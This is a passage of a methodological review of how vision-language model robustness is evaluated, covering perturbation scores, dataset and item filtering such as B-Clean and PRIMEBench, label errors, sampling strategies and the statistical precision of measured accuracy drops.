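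The published averages are also hard to reconcile with the formula. LLaVA-Vicuna gave the same answer to a blank image as to the photograph on 96.5% of VSR items, so it seems to have made almost no use of the pictures. Such a model should keep its answer after many of the swaps and so have a high A. But its average was 0.105, so it kept its answer on at most 17.5% of items if every item had a swap. Qwen3-VL, by far the most accurate model on VSR, had an average of 0.613. LLaVA-Vicuna may have reacted strongly to the wording of the captions, many items may have had no usable swap, or the program may have counted changed answers instead of unchanged ones. The averages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

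### Does each stress have its own signature?

If V, L and A measure separate weaknesses, damaging one part of the input should mainly change the matching score. Prakash and colleagues tested this by damaging inputs more severely than the probes do and recalculating all three scores. In the visual condition, they ruined the image. In the language condition, they replaced the question with an unrelated one, such as "What is the capital of France?" In the alignment condition, they reversed the relation or the meaning of the question, or told the model to give the opposite of its usual answer.

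Four models, four datasets and three conditions gave 48 checks. A check passed if the intended score changed more than the other two, in either direction. Only 18 passed, when about 16 would be expected to pass by chance. The table shows the passes by dataset, with a maximum of four in each cell, one for each model.

| Dataset | Visual | Language | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 2 | 0 | 4 |
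| POPE | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| VSR | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| VizWiz-VQA | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 11 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

Two of the zeros are on the checks that mattered most to the design. POPE was supposed to reveal guessing from language but failed all four of its language checks, and VSR was supposed to reveal confused relations but failed all four of its alignment checks.

The visual result is better than chance, but it does not mean that ruined images made models look more fragile, because V fell in all 16 cases. Once an image is badly damaged, adding blur or noise probably changes little. The formal definition in the paper's appendix counts the direction of change and requires the intended score to be the highest, so none of the 16 visual checks would meet it.

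The low totals for language and alignment are partly due to the test itself. L already averaged at least 0.91 for every model and dataset, so it had almost no room to rise. The alignment condition had little effect, changing no score by more than 0.023, and in the five checks that passed, A moved by at most 0.003. These checks were therefore very unlikely to show that the scores were separate, even if they were.

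Prakash and colleagues also tested the signatures against human judgements. Three annotators looked at 200 answers, 50 from each dataset, and judged the most likely source of error or fragility in each. They could settle on a single source for 107. The study compared these judgements with whichever of V, L and A was highest relative to its usual level for that model and dataset. The two matched in 36% of cases, compared with about 33% expected from picking one of the three sources at random. L was relatively highest for only six of the 20 answers that the annotators attributed to guessing from language. The annotators often disagreed with each other, so their judgements are a weak standard.

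Prakash and colleagues conclude that V, L and A form a joint profile of how an answer responds to pressure but do not identify its causes. They found that the three scores together helped a classifier distinguish types of failure, although no single score reliably identified one. This conclusion is sensible, but they also describe the mixing of the scores as something their design was meant to reveal rather than a failure of the probes. That is less convincing because L was near its maximum and the alignment condition changed so little.

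### Choosing datasets for coverage

Other researchers choose datasets to cover a range of abilities instead of assigning a weakness to each. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, June 2026) used eight datasets, with 14,956 items in total, to test whether training a model to reason at length changes how well it handles damaged images. The datasets covered charts, infographics, text in photographs, university-level questions and mathematics, and included the same 951 HallusionBench items.

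Covering several datasets was useful here because the same 20 image corruptions reduced accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 54.0% on ChartQA, keeping 66% of its clean accuracy, but only from 25.3% to 24.7% on MathVision, keeping 97%. (The paper's table of these ratios gives 95% for MathVision, but several of its columns appear to be in the wrong order.) Low clean accuracy does not explain the difference, because Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63.5% on clean MathVision images and also kept 97%, compared with 68% on ChartQA.

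Reasoning models showed nearly the same pattern across datasets as the models they were built from, with average correlations of 0.978 in the Qwen2.5-VL family and 0.996 in the Qwen3-VL family. Sun and colleagues conclude that robustness to image corruption is largely inherited from the original model. A single dataset could not have shown this pattern, and eight similar ones would have been a much weaker test of it.

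The study's main finding, that distracting information reduces the accuracy of reasoning models more than that of their original versions, comes from only three of its eight datasets. Sun and colleagues created Distract-Bench by adding true but irrelevant information to the images of 506 items from MathVision, MathVista and MMMU, which they chose mainly because these datasets require reasoning. In one example, the question asks which group of kittens matches a detailed description, and the added label "Five Cats" marks a wrong group that does contain five cats. Qwen2.5-VL kept 92.1% of its clean accuracy, while the five reasoning models based on it kept between 84.4% and 90.3%. The distracted images include charts and tables, but Sun and colleagues tested their separate datasets of infographics and text in photographs only with image corruptions, so the finding may not apply to those datasets.

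### Choosing datasets to show that an effect is general

A third approach is to look for the same effect in very different datasets. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (November 2025) tested whether tiny changes alter models' answers. They made 27 altered versions of each image by moving it sideways by a few pixels, resizing or tilting it, adding a thin border, and sometimes writing a short instruction such as "Answer 'Yes'" across it.

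One test suite combines NaturalBench, TextVQA, DocVQA and about 14,000 items from SeedBench. NaturalBench pairs each question with two photographs that have different answers, so a model cannot succeed by ignoring the image. TextVQA has questions about text in photographs, DocVQA has questions about documents, and SeedBench covers a range of skills such as counting and locating objects.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer changed on at least one of the 27 versions for 36% of items in NaturalBench, 38% in TextVQA, 37% in DocVQA and 34% in SeedBench. This is good evidence that the effect is not specific to one dataset, at least for this model. The evidence would have been weaker if all four datasets had contained the same kind of picture.

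Although the totals are similar, some changes affect the datasets differently. Tilting the image by 30 degrees in either direction changed at least one answer for 26% of DocVQA items and 23% of TextVQA items, but only 14% of SeedBench items. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that datasets with a lot of text are especially sensitive to rotation. Datasets chosen to show that one effect is general can therefore also show that another effect varies by dataset.

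### Predicting which result a dataset could change

A dataset is worth including if the builder can state in advance which result it could change, not just what it covers. In HalluPrism, for example, VSR covers spatial relations, so if A measures confused relations, reversing the relations in VSR should change A more than V or L. This prediction failed for all four models, but VSR was still useful to the suite because it made the prediction testable.

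POPE passes this test for measuring whether objects that often appear alongside those in an image mislead models, but it fails for detecting guessing. Its three versions could have shown that these objects are no more misleading than random ones, but accuracy fell from 90.3% to 86.5%, which showed that they are more misleading. A high L on POPE would occur whether a model was guessing or answering perfectly, so it is not evidence for or against guessing.

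The test can also show that a suite needs another dataset. HalluPrism's high V on VizWiz-VQA could be due to poor photographs or to free-form answers. A dataset with clear photographs and short free-form answers could separate these two causes. If V were just as high on that dataset, photograph quality would not be the main reason.

When a suite is built for coverage, its builder can predict how a dataset will affect the average. Qwen2.5-VL kept an average of 84.5% of its clean accuracy across the six datasets that Sun and colleagues group as "general", but the figure would be 88.2% without ChartQA. A builder who expects accuracy on charts to be unusually fragile therefore has a good reason to include ChartQA.

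## Which items can be used in a perturbation test?

Even a well-chosen dataset contains items that are unsuitable for some perturbation tests. Some items have no image to blur. In others, changing the image also changes the correct answer, models can guess the answer from the question alone, or the reference answer is wrong. Researchers filter out such items, but each filter also changes what the remaining items measure.

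### The change must reach the item

An item has to contain whatever the perturbation alters, so Prakash and colleagues dropped the 178 HallusionBench questions that come without an image. Dropping them doesn't weaken a blur test, but it does limit a study of guessing, because text-only questions show what a model answers from knowledge alone.

Wan and Wang left out datasets about text in images so that the effects of misspelled questions would not be confused with trouble reading the text in an image. Leaving them out also removed the items on which blur probably does the most harm, since blurred writing quickly becomes unreadable. A suite could instead keep these datasets and perturb only their images.

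### The correct answer must survive

If a researcher mirrors a photograph of a mug to the left of a kettle, the correct answer to "Is the mug to the left of the kettle?" changes from "yes" to "no", but the scoring program still expects "yes". If 10 of 100 items ask about left and right in this way, even a perfect model will appear to lose 10 points. The researcher can either leave these items out of the mirror test or reverse their reference answers. Whether an item is eligible depends on the change, so the same items can stay in the blur test, which doesn't swap left and right.

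Cropping can remove the object that a question is about. HalluPrism's crop keeps only the middle quarter of the picture. If a POPE question is "Is there a chair?" and the only chair stands near the edge, cropping changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no", and a model that correctly answers "no" looks fragile. Where a dataset records the positions of objects, a program can check that the crop still contains the relevant object. But discarding items that fail this check leaves mostly central objects, which may be easier to recognise.

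For text, Wan and Wang used rules in the editing program to protect each question's meaning, instead of checking it afterwards. The program never edits question words, words for quantity, direction or negation, anything containing a digit, or any word shorter than four characters. Typing errors and neighbouring-key errors change one character inside a word, but never the first or last. Scanning errors, which turn "been" into "b33n", keep the first character and any digits. The program keeps the question mark except at the highest strength.

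Two annotators then checked 300 edited questions, five for each combination of text perturbation, strength and source dataset. They judged all 300 to be readable and unchanged in meaning. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of such questions has a lower bound of 98.7%. Wan and Wang made 30,000 edited questions, so even at that bound fewer than 400 would fail the check. The annotators did not check the images, where the strongest blur could hide a small object.

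These rules protect the words in which an error would do the most damage, so the test provides little evidence of how a model handles a mistyped "left" or "not". They also leave many short questions unchanged. In "What colour is the mug?", the program can edit only "colour". The mildest setting for typing errors gives each eligible word an 8% chance of being edited, so this question would stay the same 92% of the time. Even at the strongest setting, it would stay the same about half of the time.

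A perturbation looks milder than it is when the average includes items it left unchanged. If an edit lowers accuracy by 10 points on the questions it changes but changes only half of the questions, the average drop is 5 points. Wan and Wang prepared 661,500 inputs for each model, but only 384,069 were distinct, and their average accuracies count every copy. However, when they repeated their main count of failing questions using only inputs in which both the image and the wording had changed, they found the same ones.

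### The answer should depend on the image

Blurring an image reveals little about a model's robustness if the model can answer the question without it. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) collected questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. The accuracy gained from the image ranged from 1.2 points in one domain to 77.3 in another.

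*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with the images removed and without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. They often described the missing picture in detail, and the paper calls such a description a mirage.

The 70 to 80% of accuracy that models kept without images includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 70% with the images would score about 50% by guessing at random without them, and so keep 71% of its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues state that, on every benchmark, every model's score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. But in their later experiment, Gemini-3-Pro correctly answered 32% of the questions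 in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points.

Guessing is only part of the explanation. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it did better than every multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions and answer options must therefore contain strong clues.

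Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean to remove questions that models can answer blind. The researcher runs every model in the comparison without images and deletes each question that any of them answers correctly. An optional step also deletes questions that a specially trained text-only model gets right. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. They tested the filter on three models and three benchmarks, without the optional step. The last three columns show accuracy before and after filtering.

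| Benchmark | Items kept | Removed | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 77.0% | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 74.3% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 75.3% | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, but the other two models swapped places on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. The new order is weak evidence about which is better, because they ended up only about ten questions apart on MedXpertQA-MM and five on MMMU-Pro. It is more striking that GPT-5.1 lost its eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro.

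B-Clean keeps a question only if every model answered it wrongly without the image. A model that ignored the images and repeated its blind answers would therefore score zero. The filter selects questions whose wording is misleading, as well as questions that need the image. The effect is visible on MicroVQA, where GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% with the images, although random guessing among the five options should score 20%.

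Deleting items that models can answer without the image can greatly exaggerate the effect of a perturbation. Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, give the example "What color is the toilet?", which models answer correctly without the image because most toilets are white. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of toilets, 80 of them white, and a model gets every colour right until a strong blur makes it answer "white" each time. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. If the white toilets have been deleted, the same blur lowers accuracy from 100% to zero. The fall to 80% is a better estimate of how often blur would cause errors in ordinary use, while the fall to zero is a better test of whether the model can still identify the colour from the image. A researcher who labels these items instead of deleting them can report both results.

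### How many items does a filter remove by luck?

A model without the image will sometimes guess correctly. If M models guess independently among N options, the chance that at least one of them is right is

$$P_{\mathrm{any}}=1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{M}$$

Even if the text contained no clues, B-Clean with four models would remove 94% of yes-or-no items and 68% of items with four options.

Ok and colleagues use their two-thirds threshold to remove blind-solvable items from PRIMEBench. With four models, this means that at least three must be right without the image. The chance of that is

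$$P_{2/3}=\sum_{k\geq 2M/3}\binom{M}{k}\left(\frac{1}{N}\right)^{k}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{M-k}$$

or about 31% for yes-or-no items and 5% for items with four options. The table also shows the result for twelve models, roughly the number that Ok and colleagues ran without images.

| Answer options | B-Clean, 4 models | Two-thirds rule, 4 models | B-Clean, 12 models | Two-thirds rule, 12 models |
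|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 31% | over 99.9% | 19% |
| 4 | 68% | 5% | 97% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 34% | 0.4% | 72% | under 0.01% |

Adding models therefore makes B-Clean remove more items because of lucky guesses, while the two-thirds rule removes fewer for that reason. On MMMU-Pro, B-Clean removed 1,302 of 1,730 items and the two-thirds rule removed 162. Lucky guesses could explain much of this gap. Asadi and colleagues describe the MMMU-Pro questions as having four options, and three models guessing at random would make B-Clean remove 58% of such items. Their models were also generally more capable than those Ok and colleagues ran without images, so they may have found more genuine clues in the text.

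Real models do not guess independently, and their shared biases cause a different problem. Ok and colleagues' rule classed exactly half of POPE's 9,000 items as blind-solvable, and half of POPE's reference answers are "yes". The most likely explanation is that most of the models gave the same answer, perhaps "no", to every question when the picture was withheld. The rule would then remove every item with that reference answer, and a model that always gave the other answer would score 100% on the remaining items, up from 50% on the full dataset. Researchers should therefore check the mix of answers after filtering a yes-or-no dataset.

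Joshi and colleagues, who built a suite called DatBench, ran 27 models on the questions without the images and discarded questions that too many models answered correctly. The threshold depended on the answer format. They discarded a question with an open, hard-to-guess answer if even one model got it right. They set higher thresholds for multiple-choice questions and for counting questions, where small numbers are common answers. A one-model threshold would be useless for multiple choice, because if 27 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on more than 99.9% of four-option questions.

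In DatBench's "General" group, which includes VQAv2, MMBench and MMMU-Pro, this filter removed 72% of the items. Joshi and colleagues report that models could answer more than 70% of VQAv2 without the images, but Ok and colleagues' rule flagged only 28% of it. The share of a dataset that counts as blind-solvable depends heavily on the number of models and the threshold, so it means little unless both are reported.

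A better solution is to make lucky guesses rarer before filtering. To score some multiple-choice datasets, Joshi and colleagues rotate the order of the options and give credit only if the model picks the correct answer every time. The same method would work in the run without images. A random guesser would have a 1 in 256 chance of passing all four rotations of a four-option item. With four such guessers, B-Clean would remove about 1.6% of items because of lucky guesses, instead of 68%, and would still remove items with real clues in the text.

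### How should the image be removed?

The instructions in the image-free run also affect which items a filter finds. GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without this notice in 23 subjects, lower in five and the same in two. If the prompt tells models to guess, the filter may therefore miss items that they can answer without the image.

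Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, recommend replacing an item's image with one from another item. They argue that a blank picture is an unnatural input to which models may respond unpredictably. The new image may also fit the question, though Ahmed and colleagues found this in only 2 of 3,000 pairs when they took the replacement from the same domain. It would be more common with questions like POPE's, since a random photograph of a room may well contain a chair.

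Madaan and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping the image and replacing the question with one from another item. In one example, a model shown two creatures still chose "symbiotic" when the new question asked where a giraffe was. Across 23 datasets, they found that models could guess from the image in many of the datasets meant to prevent guessing from text. Only four datasets, including POPE, mostly required both the image and the question. The main results come from a majority vote of three versions of one model, Cambrian-1, but they report that the pattern persists across model sizes and types.

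Filtering out items that a model can answer without the image still leaves items that it can answer from the image alone. These are suitable for testing blur but not typing errors, because misspelling a question does little harm if the model does not need it. A suite that perturbs both inputs should therefore include a run with replaced questions as well as one without images.

### Keeping only the items a model got right

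Some studies keep only the items that the model answered correctly on the clean run, because only those answers can change from correct to incorrect. If the model's answers vary from run to run, this selection creates a drop in accuracy even without a perturbation. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 items correctly on each run. It gets about 80 right on the first run. If the researcher keeps those 80 and runs the model again on the same unaltered inputs, it gets about 64 right, so accuracy on the selected items falls from 100% to 80%. The model would also have answered about 16 of the 20 discarded items correctly, which would have kept the total at about 80.

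Repeating the clean run solves this problem if one run is used to choose the items and the others to measure the baseline. If the model then scores 80% on the new clean runs and 72% on blurred images, the blur lowers accuracy by 8 points, not the 28 points suggested by the selection run, where the chosen items all score 100%. Keeping only items answered correctly in several clean runs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since an item with an 80% success rate has about a one-in-three chance of passing five runs in a row.

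Many researchers reduce this variation with greedy decoding, in which the model always produces the most probable next piece of text. Wan and Wang used it, but their models still sometimes gave different answers to identical inputs. Each model had 37,842 groups of identical inputs. Qwen2.5-VL varied the most. Its answers differed in 2,997 groups, and 619 of those (1.6% of all groups) had a mix of correct and incorrect answers.

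Wan and Wang reran every case in which one of the two Qwen models had passed the clean and single-change tests but failed when both inputs changed. They also reran an equal number of passing cases from the same questions. About 90% of the failures happened again, while 0.3% of Qwen2.5-VL's passing cases and 0.6% of Qwen3-VL's failed on the rerun. Random variation between runs therefore explains few of the failures.

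Greedy decoding also means that a model that picks the right one of four options by luck will usually pick it again on every clean run, so repeating the run cannot detect the lucky answer. That answer may then change after any small change to the input. Shuffling the answer options can detect luck, because a model that can answer the question should still choose the correct option.

Selecting questions by whether a model answers them correctly also gives each model a different test. For their main analysis, Wan and Wang kept only the questions that a model answered correctly on the clean input and on all 40 inputs with a single change. This left 145 questions for BLIP-2, the weakest model, and 658 for Qwen3-VL. To compare the models' sensitivity to image and text changes, they used the 469 questions that all four models answered correctly on the clean input. This makes the comparison fairer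 but excludes every question that BLIP-2 got wrong on the clean input.

### Wrong reference answers

Wrong reference answers tend to make accuracy drops look smaller. On a wrongly labelled yes-or-no item, the scoring program gives credit only when the model makes a mistake. If a share e of the labels is wrong and the model's true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy is

$$a_{\mathrm{measured}}=(1-e)a+e(1-a)=e+(1-2e)a$$

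If 10% of the labels are wrong, a true fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% appears as a fall from 82% to 66%, or 16 points instead of 20. This assumes the wrong labels are spread evenly over easy and hard items.

Keeping only items with correct clean answers can remove items with wrong labels. In the same example, the model would appear to answer 82 of 100 items correctly, and only one of those 82 would have a wrong label, compared with ten in the full set. This is a good reason to combine the selection with fresh clean runs.

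Joshi and colleagues looked for bad items directly, first flagging those that all 27 models answered incorrectly. GPT-5.2 then examined each flagged item and its reference answer, and they removed any that it judged ambiguous, wrongly labelled or too low in resolution. This eliminated 24.3% of MMMU-Pro and 43.9% of an autonomous-driving dataset, but only 2.5% of MMBench. Joshi and colleagues accept that GPT-5.2 may have rejected some valid but difficult questions.

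This filter makes the measured accuracy drop larger. Models get no credit for the removed items on the clean run, so keeping those items would add to the total without adding to the drop. Removing 420 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 items would turn a drop of 3 points into one of about 4 for the same model, so results from before and after filtering are not comparable.

The filter also misses most wrong labels on yes-or-no questions. If 27 models each have an independent 90% chance of giving the true answer, all of them will disagree with a wrong label only about 6% of the time. In the other 94% of cases, at least one model's mistake matches the label, so the item is not inspected.

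POPE takes its answers from the existing object labels in COCO, a collection of photographs. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) re-annotated POPE's images in *RePOPE* and found that labelling errors were unevenly spread across the dataset. Correcting these errors noticeably changed the ranking of models.

When annotating a whole dataset again would cost too much, people can check just the answers on which a result depends. Wan and Wang reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed only once, where a single scoring mistake would have changed the outcome. They confirmed 57 as valid failures. In four others, the program had rejected an acceptable answer, four had a problem with the input or the item's eligibility, and six remained in dispute. They also reviewed 20 passing answers, because checking only failures would miss mistakes that make a model look more robust than it is. They confirmed 16,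 found a problem with the input or eligibility in two, and could not decide on the other two.

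## How many items are needed, and how should they be sampled?

Every model must answer each item in a suite under every condition, so computing time rises quickly as the sample grows. In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, Joshi and colleagues report that a clean run over about 578,000 items took Qwen3-VL-8B 39 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and its Thinking version 167 hours. If every run took equally long, 133 image conditions plus the clean and image-free runs would take about 5,300 hours for the first model and 22,600 for the second.

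For a fixed number of answers per model, using more items means testing fewer conditions. Saxena and colleagues collected 71,820 answers per model on MMMU-Pro, from 532 items in 135 runs. The same number of answers would have covered all 1,730 items in the dataset, but in only 41 runs. The number of items a suite needs depends on the smallest accuracy drop it must detect. The best way to choose items depends on whether the researcher wants to measure drops or only to rank models.

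### Random samples

Stratified sampling sorts a dataset into categories and draws the same fraction of items at random from each. If a tenth of the questions are about art, so is a tenth of the sample. The average drop on the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the average drop on the whole dataset.

Saxena and colleagues sampled 869 items from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro in this way. They describe both as 20% samples, but 532 is about 31% of the 1,730 items that Ok and colleagues count in the standard version of MMMU-Pro. Balancing the categories does not make each category's score precise. MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects have about 18 sampled items each, so one changed answer moves a subject's score by more than five percentage points.

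Wan and Wang sampled 500 items each from GQA, OK-VQA and VQAv2. Within each dataset's quota, they balanced the question types and prioritized items with different images. Sampling in proportion to size would have been a poor choice because VQAv2 is much larger than the others. With the dataset sizes that Ok and colleagues report, a proportional sample of 1,500 would contain 1,386 items from VQAv2, 81 from GQA and 33 from OK-VQA. Equal quotas make the three results about equally precise, but the pooled average no longer describes a typical item from the combined datasets.

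### Sampling for coverage

Suzuki and Ozawa wanted a small sample that covers as many kinds of item as possible. They represented 93,996 items from 26 datasets as vectors, with similar items close together. Farthest point sampling then works as follows:

1. Pick one item at random.
2. For every item not yet in the sample, find the distance to the nearest item in the sample.
3. Add the item for which this distance is greatest.
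4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sample is large enough.

If S is the current sample and f(x) is the vector for item x, the next item is

$$x_{\mathrm{next}}=\underset{x\notin S}{\arg\max}\;\min_{s\in S}\lVert f(x)-f(s)\rVert$$

A sample of 1,000 items, about 1% of the total, ranked 27 models much as the average over all 26 datasets did, with a correlation of 0.969. The method chooses items without using any model's answers, so the correlation is not inflated by selecting items that suit those 27 models. Larger samples did not raise the correlation, which was slightly lower with 5,000 items. Suzuki and Ozawa suspect that the vectors capture broad differences between tasks well but distort finer ones.

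Random samples of 1,000 items had a correlation of only 0.836, but that comparison is unfair to random sampling because Suzuki and Ozawa drew more random items from larger datasets, while their target ranking weights every dataset equally. Drawing the same number of random items from each dataset would have been a better baseline. When they sampled only from the half of the datasets whose rankings best matched the overall ranking, random sampling reached 0.964 and farthest point sampling 0.969.

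A sample chosen for coverage also gives a poor estimate of the average drop in accuracy. Suppose that 97 of 100 photographs show nearly identical kitchens, and the other three differ from the kitchens and from each other. A farthest point sample of four would contain all three unusual photographs and one kitchen. If blur caused errors only on the unusual ones, accuracy would drop by 75 points in the sample but only 3 points in the full set. Such a sample is still useful for finding rare failures.

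### Keeping the items that separate models

Another approach is to keep the items that best distinguish strong models from weak ones. For DatBench, Joshi and colleagues ran 27 models on each item and calculated its point-biserial correlation, which compares the overall scores of the models that answered correctly with those of the models that did not:

$$r_{pb}=\frac{\bar{s}_{\mathrm{right}}-\bar{s}_{\mathrm{wrong}}}{\sigma_s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

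Here the two averages are the mean overall scores of the two groups, σ is the standard deviation of all the models' scores, and p is the share of models that answered correctly. Suppose four models score 40, 50, 70 and 80 overall. An item that only the best two answer correctly has a correlation of 0.95. An item that only the models scoring 40 and 70 answer correctly has a correlation of −0.32, which suggests that it is mislabeled or measures something other than ability.

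Joshi and colleagues ranked the items by this correlation and kept the highest-ranked ones. They also reserved up to 20% of the places for items that every model failed but that GPT-5.2 judged valid, so the suite would stay difficult for better models. The method has no rule against near-duplicates, so it could keep two almost identical items if both separate the models well.

They report that 40% of the items retain about 90% of the "discriminative power", which they define as the sum of the items' correlations. This is weak evidence for the method, because choosing the items with the highest correlations always gives the largest sum. They also point out that preserving the ranking of models is too easy a test. Their models range from about 1 billion to 10 billion parameters, and even random samples put them in nearly the right order.

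PRIMEBench, the compact suite from Ok and colleagues, removes whole datasets as well as items, in four stages.

| Stage | Rule | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Remove items that models can answer without the image, and items that all 30 models answer correctly | 270,408 of 386,324 items |
| Choosing datasets | In each of 18 categories, keep the dataset whose scores best match the category average | 222,376 items |
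| Pruning items | Keep 5% of each category, or 100 items if that is more | 11,498 items |
| Choosing categories | Try all 8,568 sets of five categories and keep the one that best reproduces the ranking from all 18 | 9,377 items |

In the second stage, when a single dataset's correlation with its category is below 0.95, Ok and colleagues add items from the category's other datasets, starting with those on which models' scores vary most. They stop at 0.95, or at the highest correlation they can reach.

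The third stage combines coverage with discrimination. The number of items to keep from a dataset depends on its size. If the number is 50, a program sorts the dataset's items into 50 groups with similar images and text, and keeps the item with the highest score q from each group:

$$q_i=v_i+\frac{0.187}{\sqrt{M}}\,\delta_i$$

The variance of the item's results across M models is v. For items marked right or wrong, this is p(1 − p), which is highest when half of the models are right and zero when all or none are. The second term favours items for which adding the image greatly changes the vector that an encoder computes from the text, which is a rough sign that the image matters. With 30 models, this term has a weight of 0.034. In tests at the 5% level it raised the correlation by 0.003, and most of the benefit came from the grouping.

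To test the pruning on new models, Ok and colleagues repeatedly split the 30 models into two random groups of 15, chose items using one group, and ranked the other group on those items. Over 20 splits, the average correlation with the ranking from the unpruned categories was 0.925. Choosing items by variance alone gave 0.906, and using DatBench's criterion gave 0.894. These gaps are about as large as the variation between splits, so the order of the methods is uncertain.

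When Ok and colleagues also used only the first group to choose the datasets and categories, the correlation with the ranking from all the cleaned datasets was 0.892. It was 0.901 when they kept five categories without pruning their items, and 0.956 when they pruned the items but kept all 18 categories. Dropping categories therefore lowered the correlation more than dropping items did. The paper's headline figure for the released suite, 0.959, is less informative about new models because they measured it on the same 30 models they used to build the suite.

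### Do compressed sets preserve accuracy drops?

All three compressed sets were tested on unaltered inputs. A compressed set that ranks models correctly on those inputs may still give the wrong drops in score when inputs are altered, because the selection of items changes which correct answers a model can lose. Two datasets can likewise rank models alike but show different drops.

PRIMEBench's first stage removes items that every model answers correctly. This doesn't affect how the models rank on clean images, but some models may get those items wrong when the images are blurred. Ok and colleagues found that all their models were right on 1,320 of 4,329 MMBench items (30%) and 5,304 of 9,000 POPE items (59%), but only 22 of 1,730 MMMU-Pro items (1%). The rule therefore removes far more items that could be useful in a blur test from some datasets than from others.

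Removing easy items from a dataset could make a model's drop in accuracy look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose every model answers the same 30 of a dataset's 100 items correctly, and blur makes one model lose its correct answers on 3 of those 30 and 14 of the other 70. Its accuracy drops by 17 points on the full dataset, but by 20 points once the 30 easy items are removed. If it instead loses 12 of the easy items and 5 of the others, the drop is still 17 points on the full dataset, but only about 7 points on the reduced one.

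Keeping the items that separate models also widens the gaps between the models' scores. In DatBench's "General" group, Joshi and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B outscored InternVL2-2B by 18 points on the filtered items before this selection and by 51 points after it. This makes small differences in ability easier to see, but an accuracy drop on the selected items can't be taken as the drop on the original dataset.

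A proper validation would start with results for several models on every item, both clean and perturbed. The researcher would use some of the models to choose a subset, then compare the remaining models' drops on the subset with their drops on the full dataset under each condition. The comparison should report the error in percentage points, since a subset could rank the drops correctly while doubling all of them. It should also include a stratified random sample of the same size, because the chosen subset is only worth using to estimate drops if its errors are smaller than the random sample's. Testing the subset on types of perturbation not used in the selection would show whether it works for new ones.

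Two experiments come close to this. Ok and colleagues tested whether their selected items could rank slightly different versions of one model, which is harder than ranking unrelated models. In the eight sets of versions that the full test could rank reliably, the correlations ranged from 0.87 to 1.00. This is encouraging for small differences, but the images were clean. Wan and Wang used complete results from perturbed inputs and tested their selections on held-out images, but they reduced the number of conditions, not the number of items.

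Unless a compressed set has been validated on performance drops, a stratified random sample is the safer choice for measuring robustness. It may need more items than a compressed set needs for ranking, but its error is predictable.

### How precise is a measured drop?

To calculate that error, give each item a value of 1 if the perturbation turns a correct answer wrong, −1 if it turns a wrong answer correct, and 0 if neither happens. Let b be the share of items that turn wrong and c the share that turn correct. The average value is b − c, which is the accuracy drop. The average of the squared values is b + c, because 1 and −1 both have a square of 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so for n independent items the standard error of the drop is

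$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that 8% of 532 items change from correct to wrong and 3% change from wrong to correct. Accuracy drops by 5 points, with a standard error of 1.42 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so the drop is 5 points plus or minus 2.8.

This calculation requires each item's clean and perturbed results. If a paper reports only that accuracy fell from 36% to 31% on 532 items, a reader who treats the two scores as independent gets a margin of error of 5.7 points. Using the paired results roughly halves that margin, which would otherwise take about four times as many items.

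The table gives the 95% margin, in percentage points, for three invented perturbations.

| Items | 3% turn wrong, 1% turn correct | 8% and 3% | 25% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| 532 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 869 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 1,500 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 4,329 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The first row matters for PRIMEBench, which keeps only 100 items each for academic knowledge and hallucination, while 7,033 of its 9,377 items are for visual reasoning. A 5-point drop in one of the small categories could easily be due to chance.

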